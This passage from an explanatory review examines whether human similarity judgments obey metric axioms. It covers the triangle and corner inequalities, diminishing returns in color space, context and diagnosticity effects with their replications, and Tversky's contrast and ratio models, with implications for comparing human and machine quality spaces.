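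Some violations would occur even if people pressed keys at random. To estimate how many, the team checked every possible combination of three ratings and found that 25% broke the inequality. For each triplet, it then tested whether more than 25% of participants violated the inequality. The rate was significantly above 25% for 4 of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 others, while chance would produce about one significant result in each set. The violation rate was 41.4% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and 49.7% for India, Pakistan and Iran. The highest rate was 59.4%, for razor, knife and fork.

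A rating of 1 for either of the supposedly similar pairs makes a violation impossible, because the product is then zero. When the team excluded those responses, the baseline rose to 33%. The number of significant triplets rose to 14 of 21 for the general items but fell to 3 of 19 for the countries, which was no longer significantly more than chance (p = 0.067). The evidence for violations among countries, the domain of the famous Jamaica example, is therefore fairly weak.

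The baseline is also a poor match for the hypothesis under test. It describes someone who chooses all three ratings at random, but the question is how often someone whose true similarities obey the inequality would violate it by mistake. That rate depends on the triplet. If someone rates two of the pairs at 7, the third must score at least 5.5 to satisfy the inequality. A person who wavers between 5 and 6 on the third would violate it half the time, and a person who chose only that rating at random would violate it 56% of the time.

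Yearsley and colleagues argue that 25% is, if anything, too high, because people's three ratings are likely to be correlated and three equal ratings can never violate the inequality. But 25% could easily be too low for the triplets they used, because they selected ones in which the ratings should be unequal.

A stricter standard is a violation rate of 50%. If everyone's true similarities obeyed the inequality, and errors were as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, roughly half of responses at most should violate it. Only two of the 40 triplets exceeded that rate. One was razor, knife and fork, and the other was feather, fur and bear, at 54.3%, which is not reliably above half with 197 people. This standard would miss triplets for which a large minority of people really do violate the inequality, so it doesn't show that the other violations were mistakes. To separate real violations from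 errors, researchers would need the same people to rate the same triplets several times.

The size of the violations varied consistently from triplet to triplet, so carelessness alone does not explain them. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.70 for countries and 0.84 for other items. Still, nobody rated an item against itself, so a rating of 9 need not mean that two items are identical. Suppose someone gives ratings of 7, 7 and 4. The team's conversion turns them into similarities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.375, which violate the inequality because 0.375 is less than 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. If the top rating stands for a similarity of 0.6 instead of 1, they become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.225, and the violation disappears. Multiplying every similarity by 0.6 adds about 0.51 to every distance, so this is the problem of the arbitrary constant again.

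### Would a violation mean that there is no underlying space?

People's similarity judgments can clearly violate the triangle inequality even if they depend on distances that obey it. People may compare Jamaica with Cuba by geography, and Cuba with Russia by politics. Suppose the geographical distances are 1 for Jamaica and Cuba and 9 for the other two pairs, while the political distances are 1 for Cuba and Russia and 9 for the other two pairs. Both sets obey the triangle inequality. But if people use whichever standard makes a pair look more alike, the distances become 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia, which violate it.

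The psychologist Carol Krumhansl proposed an explanation of this kind in 1978, in which items far apart in the whole space can be close in the part that represents what they share. Yearsley and colleagues object that her theory doesn't predict when people will use only part of the space, or which part. The objection is fair, because a theory that allows a different standard for every pair can explain any result.

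Yearsley and colleagues prefer a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory, without its physics. In the simplest version, each concept is a line through a common point, and the similarity of two concepts is the squared cosine of the angle between their lines. If Cuba's line is 30 degrees from Jamaica's on one side and 30 degrees from Russia's on the other, Cuba's similarity to each is 0.75. Jamaica and Russia are then 60 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.25, well below the required minimum of 0.56.

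But the angles obey the triangle inequality, because 30 + 30 equals 60. This version of the model keeps an ordinary distance between concepts and violates the multiplicative inequality by replacing Shepard's linking function. Yearsley and colleagues call it a toy model and expect real concepts to need more than one dimension each, in which case angles may not be enough to describe them. Their ratings don't distinguish between similarities with no underlying distance and similarities related to a distance by a different curve from Shepard's.

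### The corner inequality

Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, avoided having to choose a linking function by assuming that the space has what they called segmental additivity. This means that distances along the shortest path between two items add up, like distances between towns on a straight road. If e lies on the shortest path between a and c, then d(a,e) + d(e,c) = d(a,c). The triangle inequality alone does not require this, because it allows every detour to be longer than the direct distance.

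To see how the assumption helps, imagine four circles that differ in size and shade:

- a is small and pale.
- b is small and dark.
- c is large and dark.
- e is medium-sized and medium gray.

Circle e lies between a and c on both attributes. Circle b is at a corner, because it has the same size as a and the same shade as c. If e is on the shortest path from a to c, the argument runs as follows:

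1. By additivity, d(a,e) + d(e,c) = d(a,c).
2. By the triangle inequality, d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c).
3. Therefore d(a,e) + d(e,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c).

The route through the middle cannot be longer than the route through the corner, so e cannot be farther from both a and c than b is. This is the corner inequality, and a researcher can test it without summing any ratings. If people judge both a and c to be more similar to b than to e, then either additivity or the triangle inequality is false.

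Tversky and Gati expected people to judge items this way because an exact match on one attribute is striking. Under their coincidence hypothesis, items that differ on two attributes seem more dissimilar than the two assumptions allow, given how dissimilar items that differ on only one seem.

They tested the hypothesis with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, each varying on two attributes. Some studies used judgments of similarity or dissimilarity, and others used classification, inference or recognition errors. All of them supported the hypothesis, but the size of the effect depended on how easily people could distinguish the levels of each attribute and how transparent the two-attribute structure was. The range of tasks makes this stronger evidence than the experiment by Yearsley and colleagues, because a quirk of rating scales cannot explain recognition errors.

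### Which distances a failure rules out

Tversky and Gati concluded that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity cannot both hold for items of this kind. Later authors have sometimes left segmental additivity out of that conclusion. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *REFRESH*, for instance, say that similarity judgments can violate the triangle inequality when one item matches each of two others on a different attribute. Their example uses distances of 1, 1 and 10, which do violate it, but the corner comparisons alone don't establish distances like these.

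A calculation with the four circles shows why. Suppose the small and large circles are 2 units apart in size, the pale and dark ones are 2 units apart in shade, and e is exactly in the middle. The table gives the distances under three rules, all of which satisfy every metric axiom. The "city-block" rule adds the differences in size and shade. The last rule adds the square roots of those differences.

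| Rule | a to b (corner) | a to e (middle) | a to c (opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, straight line | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| City-block, size plus shade | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

Distances to c follow the same pattern, because the arrangement is symmetrical. If people judge b to be more similar than e to both a and c, their judgments fit neither the Euclidean rule, which puts e closer, nor the city-block rule, which makes b and e equally close. Their judgments do fit the sum of square roots, which obeys the triangle inequality but not additivity. Under this rule, the path from a to c through e is 4.00 units long, while the direct distance is 2.83.

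A failure of the corner inequality therefore rules out every distance for which e lies on an additive path between a and c. Euclidean and city-block distances belong to a family that raises each difference to a power r of 1 or more, adds the results and takes the r-th root. The failure rules out this whole family. For these distances, e doesn't have to be exactly halfway between a and c, only between them in both size and shade.

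The result holds for any linking function, because the test uses only the order of the distances, which a linking function leaves unchanged. It is therefore a direct problem for non-metric multidimensional scaling, which usually places the items in a Euclidean space. A distance without additive paths might still fit the judgments.

Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, built such a distance from Shepard's law. They represented each item by its similarity to all other items, in a mathematical space with its own natural distance. When every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, the distance between two items is √(2 − 2s), where s is their similarity. This distance never exceeds √2, however different the items are, and the distances between successive items along a path do not add up to the distance between its ends.

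For the similarities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 from the earlier example, this formula gives distances of about 0.77, 0.77 and 1.18, which satisfy the triangle inequality. The same similarities violated the inequality when Shepard's law was used to convert them directly into distances. A researcher can keep the triangle inequality by giving up additivity, but an isometry test would then have to use the same unusual distance for both systems.

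### Separable and integral attributes

Tversky and Gati's conclusion applies to separable attributes, which people can easily judge one at a time, such as size and color. Other attributes are integral, which means that differences in one interfere with judgments of the other. Sanborn and colleagues give hue and saturation as an example. It is hard to ignore how vivid a red is while judging its exact hue, so when two reds have the same saturation, the match isn't obvious enough to make them seem especially alike.

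In *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, Hyman and Well found that the Euclidean rule suited people's similarity judgments when each item was a single patch of color. They also made cards in which one part varied only on the first dimension and another part only on the second, so that people could tell the two differences apart. Their results suggested that the city-block rule may suit simple items with perceptually distinct dimensions. Separating the dimensions can therefore change which distance rule is appropriate, even when the items are still colors.

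Whether dimensions are separable or integral is a matter of degree and varies between people. Sanborn and colleagues describe evidence that adults classify items by exact matches on a single attribute more often than children do, and that color experts treat the dimensions of color as more separable than other people do. Training can also make hue and saturation more separable. Two people could therefore combine the same differences in different ways because of their age or profession.

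This helps explain why distance models have worked well for color. Researchers usually show single patches, and most people cannot easily separate a patch's hue from its saturation. A good Euclidean map of colors therefore doesn't show that a similar map would work for plants or faces. Likewise, a successful match between a person's color space and a machine's doesn't show that their spaces for plants or faces would match.

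### Color differences that are less than the sum of their parts

Even color causes problems for additivity. Color scientists have long treated the difference between two distant colors as the sum of small differences along the shortest path between them. This is an assumption of Riemannian geometry, which lets the size of a small step vary from place to place but still measures long distances by adding small ones. The key requirement in *Proximity matters*, Brainard's commentary on a 2022 experiment by Roxana Bujack and colleagues, is the same additivity that Tversky and Gati used.

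Bujack and colleagues showed people three grays at a time and asked which of two comparison grays was more similar to a reference gray. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* reports that the experiment used 320 such triads, with 250 to 300 responses to each. The team compared a model that placed the grays along a line and predicted choices from the distances between them with one that also let the perceived difference grow more slowly as the distance increased. The second model predicted new responses substantially better. A large difference between two grays looked smaller than the sum of the smaller steps between them, an effect known as diminishing returns.

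Diminishing returns are consistent with the triangle inequality. Suppose black and mid-gray are 5 units apart, mid-gray and white are also 5 apart, and black and white are 8 apart. The triangle inequality holds because 8 is less than 5 + 5. Only additivity fails, because it requires black and white to be exactly 10 apart. The triangle inequality would fail only if they were more than 10 apart, but Bujack and colleagues found that the direct distance was less than the sum of the smaller ones.

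Brainard raises two caveats. The team made the plausible but untested assumption that the shortest path between two grays runs only through other grays. The team also pooled responses from many people, and it is unclear whether a group average could violate additivity even if no individual's judgments do.

Stark, Turton and Bujack, in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, extended the experiment to two lines, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. They chose lines where earlier measures of color difference and studies of constant hue agreed as closely as possible on the shortest path. With 755 participants, they found diminishing returns on both lines. But this study also pooled responses, and its choice of lines still depended on existing color formulas.

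These results weaken the case against the triangle inequality. Tversky and Gati showed that at least one of two assumptions fails for separable attributes, and the color experiments give an independent reason to doubt additivity. Gati and Tversky's *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions* gives another reason to doubt it. In similarity judgments by 244 students, qualitative attributes appeared curved compared with quantitative ones. This conflicts with the idea that a difference on one attribute is the gap between two positions on a scale. If distances don't add up along one attribute, we have little reason to expect them to add up across two.

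However, diminishing returns do not fully explain the coincidence effect. In a statement from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bujack suggested that color space might be an ordinary space with an added function that shortens long distances, though she said the team could not yet prove this. Such a function would leave the order of the distances unchanged. In the example of the circles, under the Euclidean rule, e would still be closer to a than b is, so the corner inequality would still hold. Reversing that order requires shortening the differences in size and shade separately before combining them, as the sum of square roots does.

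Stark and colleagues also found that one shortening function is not enough for color. The function that best described the green–pink line predicted choices on the blue–orange line less well than the function fitted to the blue–orange line. So two color differences of the same length on a standard map can shrink by different amounts, depending on where they are.

Building a quality space from small steps is a problem if large distances are not the sum of small ones. Rosenthal's count of just noticeable steps, for example, assumes that they are. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* reports that a locally Euclidean metric describes differences near the threshold of detection well, but that judgments of larger differences violate the assumptions of a globally Euclidean space. A machine could therefore match a person on every just noticeable step and still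 differ from that person in how different it judges red and green to be. A researcher who added up the machine's small steps but asked the person to rate large differences directly could also find a mismatch that came entirely from using two methods.

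## Context effects and unequal self-similarity

People may judge the same two items to be more or less alike depending on which other items they see. This doesn't violate any metric axiom. Suppose someone's distances are 4 from Austria to Sweden, 5 from Austria to Hungary and 8 from Sweden to Hungary when Poland is also on the list, but 6, 3 and 8 when Norway replaces Poland. Both sets of distances can be symmetric, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. But no single set of distances fits both contexts, and the averages of 5, 4 and 8 don't match the person's judgments in either one.

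This is a separate problem for an isometry test, which needs one dissimilarity matrix for each system. If a researcher tested the person with Poland on the list and a machine with Norway, the two would fail the test even if they responded identically in every setting. A match in one setting also wouldn't guarantee a match in another.

### Tversky's diagnosticity experiments

Tversky asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, but the third option was Poland for one group and Norway for the other.

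| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Sweden ranked above Hungary in the first group but below it in the second. This reversal would also be a problem for a comparison based only on the order of similarities.

Tversky explained the result by how people sort the countries into groups. When he asked other participants to divide each set of four into two pairs, 60% paired Austria with Sweden when the set included Poland, and 96% paired Austria with Hungary when it included Norway. He called a feature diagnostic if it helps people sort the items in front of them. Being real doesn't help people sort ordinary animals, because they are all real, but it does once the set includes a centaur or a mermaid. He proposed that people give diagnostic features more weight, which makes items in the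 same group seem more alike.

The effect was larger for drawings of faces. People chose which of three faces was most like a neutral one. Everyone saw the same frowning face and the same smiling face, but the third face smiled for one group of 50 and frowned for the other. When the third face frowned instead of smiling, the original frowning face's share of choices fell from 44% to 12%, and the original smiling face's share rose from 42% to 80%.

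Most shifts were much smaller than those in the Austrian example, averaging 9 percentage points across 20 sets of countries, compared with 35 for Sweden and 24 for Hungary. Tversky and Gati also had two groups of 33 rank the three options instead of choosing one. The average shift in first places was 11 points, but Sweden's share moved by only 3 points and Hungary's by 15. The Austrian example is therefore unusually favorable to Tversky's theory, and the size of its shifts varied a lot between samples.

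### Did any similarity change?

Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, pointed out that an added option can take choices from the option most like it without changing any similarity. This is called a substitution effect. Suppose half of people always find Sweden more similar to Austria than Hungary is, and the other half always find the opposite. When Poland is on the list, some of the people who favor Hungary may pick Poland. When Norway is there instead, some of those who favor Sweden may pick Norway. People then choose Sweden more often when Poland is on the list and Hungary more often when Norway is, as Tversky found.

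Substitution can only explain effects up to a certain size. Anyone who picks Sweden as most like Austria when Poland is on the list finds Sweden more like Austria than Hungary is, and anyone who picks Hungary when Norway is on the list finds the opposite. If these opinions are fixed, nobody can belong to both groups, so the two shares can't add up to more than 100% in the population. They add up to 109% for Austria, but only 84% for a similar set of countries compared with Israel. With 35 people in each group, the 109% has a standard error of about 12 points, so the excess over 100% could easily be chance. The faces provide stronger evidence against fixed opinions, with a total of 124% and a standard error of about 9 points.

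A total below 100% doesn't rule out a real change in similarity. Rankings provide a fairer test, because a researcher can ignore the added option and check whether the order of the other two changes. Tversky and Gati collected rankings but analyzed only which country came first. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples, asking people first to choose one option and then to rank all three. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points. Positive numbers are shifts in the direction Tversky predicted.

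| Items and participants | Shift in first choices | Shift in the order of the two original options |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 254 Dutch students | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, 202 online workers | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries, 198 Dutch students | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, 201 online workers | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Evers and Lakens reproduced the shift in first choices, but it averaged 4.75 points, smaller than Tversky's. After they removed substitution, the combined effect was 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.25), which is consistent with no effect or a small one. They suggest that the result for faces among online workers is either a false positive or a sign that diagnosticity depends on features people can see directly. But the Dutch students saw the same faces and showed no effect, so visible features can't fully explain the result.

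The online replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, lists this as the only replication of Tversky's paper and records the outcome as mixed. The earlier attempts that Evers and Lakens reviewed give the theory little more support. A study in China and Australia found no significant shift, and neither did two class exercises that Lakens ran. The most favorable result came from Medin and Kroll, who used geometric shapes and removed substitution by asking for rankings. The option that Tversky's theory favored ranked above the competing option 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

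In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) avoided substitution by adding an option so unlike the target that people chose it less than 1% of the time. In some trials, the added option shared a feature with one of the two main options that the target lacked. Tversky's theory predicts that people will group these two options together and so choose the main one less often. The 88 students chose it slightly more often than the other main option, 50.2% to 49.0%. Most of the shift in Tversky's country experiments was therefore probably due to substitution.

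### Context effects that substitution cannot explain

An added option can also make people more likely to choose the option it resembles. This attraction effect breaks the rule that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* calls this rule regularity. Substitution obeys it, because the added option only takes choices away from the existing ones. Medin and colleagues report a very strong attraction effect in similarity judgments. People chose an option more often when the third item resembled it but was a worse match for the target. Under diagnosticity, they should choose that option less often, because they would tend to group the two similar options apart from the target.

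Goldstone and colleagues found another context effect in choices between only two options. In each trial, a student saw a wedge-shaped figure and decided which of two others was more like it. The 58 students judged figures that varied in angle, size and redness. Figure A was slightly closer to the target than B on two of these attributes, but B was much closer on the third. The same pattern held for B compared with C, and for C compared with A. The experimenters adjusted the figures for each student so that all three attributes had about equal influence.

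In 61% of trials, students chose the figure that was much closer on one attribute. As a result, 25 of the 58 students usually chose B over A, C over B and A over C. Another 8 usually made the opposite choice in all three comparisons, which also produces a circle. Fixed distances cannot explain either pattern, because if B is closer to the target than A, and C is closer than B, then C must be closer than A. Random choices would have produced circles for about 14 or 15 students, not 33. But no circles appeared in pilot tests when the experimenters didn't adjust the figures, so the effect may matter only when two options are almost equally similar to the target.

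### The rest of the list as context

Researchers who want a full dissimilarity matrix usually ask people to rate one pair at a time. No third option can then draw choices away, but the other pairs on the list can still affect the ratings. Tversky predicted an extension effect, in which a feature shared by every item on a list has little influence on the ratings but gains influence if the list also includes items without it.

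He and Gati tested the prediction with eight pairs of neighboring European countries and eight pairs of neighboring American ones. Some groups rated only European or only American pairs, while others rated a mixture. Ratings on the 20-point scale averaged 0.57 points higher in the mixed lists (t(15) = 2.11, p < 0.05). But nearly all of the increase came from the American pairs, which rose by 1.0 point, while the European pairs rose by 0.14. The rating for Sweden and Norway fell from 17.1 to 15.0. If the mixed lists had made being European more important, the European pairs should have risen more. A different group rated each list, so part of the result may come from differences in how the groups used the scale.

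Sjöberg had already found that string instruments seemed more alike when the list also included a clarinet. Tversky noted that people tend to give about the same average rating on any list, so adding dissimilar pairs could raise the ratings of the others. His experiment avoided this problem because every pair consisted of neighboring countries on the same continent. But the tendency is still a problem for an isometry test, because the same rating can stand for different degrees of similarity on different lists.

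The choice of items can also hide part of how people represent them. *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning* gives the example of 20 sentences that vary in the kinds of nouns and verbs they contain. If there are fewer kinds of verbs than nouns, people may notice the verbs first and base their ratings on them. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the nouns don't affect how people represent the sentences. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, raise the issue of context for vision models trained on human similarity judgments. Giving a person and a machine the same list in the same format removes one source of false mismatches, but a match on one list might not hold for another.

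### More similar and more different at once

The wording of the question can change the result even when the items stay the same. Researchers often calculate dissimilarity by subtracting similarity ratings from the top of the scale, which assumes that difference ratings would be the reverse of similarity ratings. This assumption is usually a good approximation. When Tversky collected both kinds of ratings for 21 pairs of countries, the correlation between the two was −0.98.

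Tversky and Gati found that judgments of similarity and difference are not always opposites. They asked people to choose between a well-known pair of countries and a less familiar one. In a group of 30 asked which pair was more similar, 67% picked West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. In another group of 30 asked which pair was more different, 70% also picked the two Germanys. If the two questions were exact opposites, these percentages would add up to 100. Across 20 such choices the sum averaged 113.5, and in six of them a majority picked the well-known pair for both questions.

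No distance can make one pair both closer together and farther apart than another. Tversky's explanation is that people concentrate on shared features when they judge similarity and on differences when they judge difference, and they know more shared features and more differences for familiar countries. Medin and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Shafir on a custody dispute in which one parent had more good qualities and more bad ones than the other. People tended to pick that parent both when asked who should get custody and when asked who should not. The effect may therefore come partly from how people look for reasons to choose, and not only from similarity itself.

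### Similar in what respect?

East and West Germany were alike in culture but very different in politics, so it isn't obvious how similar they were overall. In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that this difficulty is general. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, so calling them similar means nothing until someone says in what respect. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) reports that he thought the phrase "is similar to" was "little more than a blank to be filled". Once someone fills the blank, the word "similar" seems unnecessary. If John and Bill are similar because both are keen chess players, we can just say that they are keen chess players.

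If Goodman is right, a dissimilarity matrix partly depends on which respects people had in mind when they compared the items. Two people with the same experiences could then produce different matrices because they interpreted the question differently.

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but argue that the comparison itself systematically determines which respects are relevant. They asked 24 students to list what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One could have three prongs or four, depending on whether a bent part at the end counted. Students tended to see three prongs when they compared it with a clearly three-pronged figure and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. Across the ambiguous drawings, an average of about 16 descriptions agreed with the comparison figure and 5 did not. The tendency remained when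 students were listing differences.

Students attributed incompatible features to the same drawing, which goes further than giving some features more weight. Goldstone and colleagues point out that multidimensional scaling cannot give an item a consistent position if people consider different properties in each comparison. Medin and colleagues found a related effect with words. Sunrise was rated more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when a separate group rated each pair, but the order reversed when people compared sunrise with both words at once.

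Their other reply to Goodman is that similarity judgments usually combine many properties, and a list of respects doesn't explain how people combine them. Tversky and Gati likewise argue that similarity varies with context in a lawful way. These replies are good reasons to keep studying similarity, but they give weaker support to an isometry test. Even if researchers can predict how someone's matrix changes with context, they still have to decide which of the resulting matrices to compare.

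Goodman's objection is weaker for simple perceptual qualities. Tversky thought that people have little doubt about which features matter when they compare colors or sounds. A defender of quality spaces could limit them to similarities that the perceptual system fixes. Medin and colleagues consider this restriction too narrow for a general theory, partly because people respond to abstract relations even in purely visual displays, such as when they notice that the left shape is larger and darker than the right one in each of two displays. But the restriction may be reasonable for single patches of color.

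### Is everything equally similar to itself?

Tversky gave two reasons to doubt minimality, but no figures for either. Minimality seems the hardest axiom to break, because it is difficult to imagine anything more like an item than the item itself. One reason is that when people judge whether two identical items are the same or different, they answer "same" more often for some items than for others. If the rate of "same" answers measures similarity, some items are more similar to themselves than others are, which minimality rules out.

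In recognition experiments, people also mistake some items for one particular other item more often than they identify them correctly. Suppose that when people hear tone a, they call it b 50% of the time and a 40% of the time. If these rates measure similarity, a is more similar to b than to itself.

Both arguments assume that the rates measure only similarity, but, as with asymmetric confusions, the rates also depend on how readily people give each answer. People may also fail to call two identical letters the same because they saw them too briefly, not because the letters seemed different. This evidence shows that raw confusion rates are not distances, but it is weak evidence that anything seems unlike itself.

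Direct ratings don't settle the question either. Medin and colleagues observe that "Robins are similar to robins" sounds odd because robins are identical to robins. People asked to rate an item against itself may choose the top rating because they know it is the logical answer. Marjieh and colleagues' question about enzymes avoids this oddness, but the few violations it produced may have been noise.

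Some studies collect ratings of how similar an item is to itself, then lose that information in the analysis. Kawakita and colleagues counted 4,371 pairs, which must include each color paired with itself, because 93 colors form only 4,278 pairs of different colors. But they then used the judgments to represent each color as a point, which set every color's distance from itself to zero.

Unequal self-similarity can also affect the distances between different items. Suppose people answer "same" 95% of the time when a is paired with itself, 70% when b is paired with itself, and 60% when a is paired with b in either order. Without correction, Shepard's law gives a distance of 0.51 between a and b. The formula that Marjieh and colleagues used, which here divides by the geometric mean of the two self-similarities, raises the similarity of a and b to 0.74 and reduces the distance to 0.31. The correction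 makes sense if people answered "same" less often for b because it was harder to perceive. But if b really seems less similar to itself than a does to itself, the correction removes a real difference between the two items.

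## Feature models and matching by features

Tversky proposed that people judge similarity by comparing features rather than by distance. On his account, people find a bus and a car similar because both have wheels and an engine, and different because only the bus has a route number. His formula for this comparison lets similarity depend on the direction of the question, the context and the items themselves. It also suggests another way to compare a person with a machine, which is to check whether they use matching features to sort the same items.

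### The contrast model

Tversky named his formula the contrast model:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

- A and B are the sets of features that a and b have. A feature can be a part such as a wheel, a property such as a color, or something abstract such as complexity.
- A∩B contains the features that both items have, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has.
- f measures the salience of a set of features and is never negative. f(A) is the overall salience of a.
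- θ, α and β are weights, also never negative. They apply to the shared features, the features only the subject has and the features only the referent has.

He derived the formula from five assumptions about which pairs people find more similar than others:

- Matching: similarity depends only on the three sets of features.
- Monotonicity: more shared features, or fewer distinctive ones, make a pair more similar. If the features of block letters are their lines, E is more similar to F than to I.
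- Independence: the joint effect of two of the sets doesn't depend on the third. Suppose one pair of faces is more similar than another when the second face in each pair has straight eyebrows. It must still be the more similar pair when those eyebrows are curved.
- Solvability: the items are varied enough to supply the combinations of features that the proof needs.
- Invariance: if two changes in features have equal effects when both items share the features, they also have equal effects when only one item has them.

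Tversky proved that if these assumptions hold, some scale f and some weights exist for which the formula ranks all pairs as people do. He often also assumed feature additivity, meaning that the combined salience of two separate groups of features is the sum of their saliences. *New axioms for the contrast model of similarity* (Osherson, 1987) proposed a different set of axioms for the additive version. Any test of the assumptions also tests the researcher's choice of features, because independence may hold for one list of features and fail for another.

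### Asymmetry and the triangle inequality from feature counts

Suppose Jamaica has four features, and Cuba and Russia have six each. Jamaica and Cuba share three, Cuba and Russia share a different three, and Jamaica and Russia share none. Every feature has a salience of 1.

Tversky expected people to concentrate on the subject of a comparison, which makes α larger than β. With θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the similarities are:

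- Jamaica to Cuba: 3 − 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8
- Cuba to Jamaica: 3 − 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0

Subtracting one direction from the other gives the general rule:

S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)] = (α − β) × [f(B) − f(A)]

The last step uses additivity, since the shared features add the same amount to f(A) and f(B). When α exceeds β and b is more salient than a, the difference is positive, so a is more similar to b than b is to a. The asymmetry disappears if the items are equally salient or if α equals β, which Tversky expected when people judge how similar two things are to each other. The rule predicts the direction of the asymmetry in the country ratings but not its size, because α and β can take any values that fit.

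The formula also lets self-similarity differ between items. Comparing an item with itself leaves only θf(A), which is 6 for Cuba and 4 for Jamaica. But the formula never makes an item more similar to something else than to itself, since two items cannot share more features than either one has.

Whether the model violates the triangle inequality depends on the constant used to convert similarities to distances. With α and β both at 0.5, the similarities are 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 0 for Cuba and Russia, and −5 for Jamaica and Russia. Subtracting them from 4 gives distances of 3, 4 and 9, which violate the inequality. As with ratings, a large enough constant would remove the violation. Tversky's theorem leaves the zero point of S arbitrary, so the model gives no reason to prefer either constant.

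Tversky also reports a theorem by his collaborator Sattath. If f is additive and α equals β, a different set of feature weights gives exactly the same similarities when similarity is written as a constant minus the total weight of the distinctive features. That total obeys the triangle inequality, so such a model always agrees with some distance, although the distance need not be Euclidean. The contrast model captures violations that no distance can reproduce mainly by letting α and β differ and by letting the weights change from one task to another.

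### Context as a change in salience

To explain context effects, Tversky let f, the salience of features, depend on the items present. Suppose Austria and Sweden are both non-communist, Austria and Hungary are both in Central Europe, and Sweden and Hungary each have one further feature with a salience of 1. When Poland is on the list, being non-communist has a salience of 3 and being Central European a salience of 2. With θ = 1 and the other weights at 0.5, Austria's similarity is 1.5 to Sweden and 0 to Hungary. If Norway replaces Poland and the two saliences swap, Austria's similarity becomes 0 to Sweden and 1.5 to Hungary.

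The model can therefore describe a reversal, but the assumed change in salience is what produces it. Tversky's diagnosticity principle specifies which features should gain weight, but Evers and Lakens found little sign of the predicted change once they removed substitution.

Changing the weights also explains how one pair can be both more similar and more different than another. Suppose a well-known pair of countries has 10 shared and 10 distinctive features, and a less familiar pair has 4 of each. If shared features count double in similarity judgments, the well-known pair scores 20 − 10 = 10 and the less familiar pair scores 8 − 4 = 4. If they count half in difference judgments, the scores are 10 − 5 = 5 and 4 − 2 = 2, so the well-known pair scores higher on both similarity and difference.

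### The ratio model and Bayesian generalization

Tversky offered a second formula, the ratio model, which keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

S(a,b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)]

Every item now has a similarity of 1 to itself, so 1 − S is a natural measure of distance, with every item at distance 0 from itself. The table applies this measure to the same three countries. Jamaica and Russia share no features, so the distance between them is always 1.

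| Weights | Jamaica to Cuba | Cuba to Russia | Sum | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.24 | holds |
| α = β = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | fails |

This distance obeys the triangle inequality for any sets of features when both weights are 1 and f is additive, but some sets of features can violate it when both weights are 0.5. Whether similarity behaves like a distance can therefore depend on how heavily people weigh differences, even if the features stay the same.

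In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths derived a version of the ratio model from a theory of rational inference. Suppose someone learns that Jamaica has a certain property and wonders whether Cuba has it too. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. List the hypotheses about which countries have the property, such as all islands or all members of the Commonwealth.
2. Discard every hypothesis that leaves out Jamaica.
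3. Weight each remaining hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand and how likely it made Jamaica as an example.
4. Divide the total weight of the hypotheses that include Cuba by the total weight of all that remain.

If belonging to each hypothesized set counts as a feature, the probability of generalizing from Jamaica to Cuba is the weight of their shared features divided by the weight of all Jamaica's features. This is the ratio model with a weight of 1 on the features only Jamaica has and 0 on the features only Cuba has. With the counts above, the probability is 3/4 from Jamaica to Cuba and 3/6 from Cuba to Jamaica. Marjieh and colleagues asked people for a probability of this kind in their question about enzymes.

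The derivation gives a reason for Tversky's assumption that both shared and distinctive features matter. It also implies that rarer features should have more weight if examples are drawn at random from the true set, because each member of a smaller set is more likely to be drawn.

But Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, points out that Tenenbaum and Griffiths's asymmetry is in the wrong direction. They treated the item already known to have the property as the referent, which makes Cuba's similarity to Jamaica 0.75 and Jamaica's to Cuba 0.5. On Tversky's account, Jamaica's similarity to Cuba should be higher because Jamaica is less salient. Treating the known item as the subject would correct the direction, but the theory of inference gives no reason to do so.

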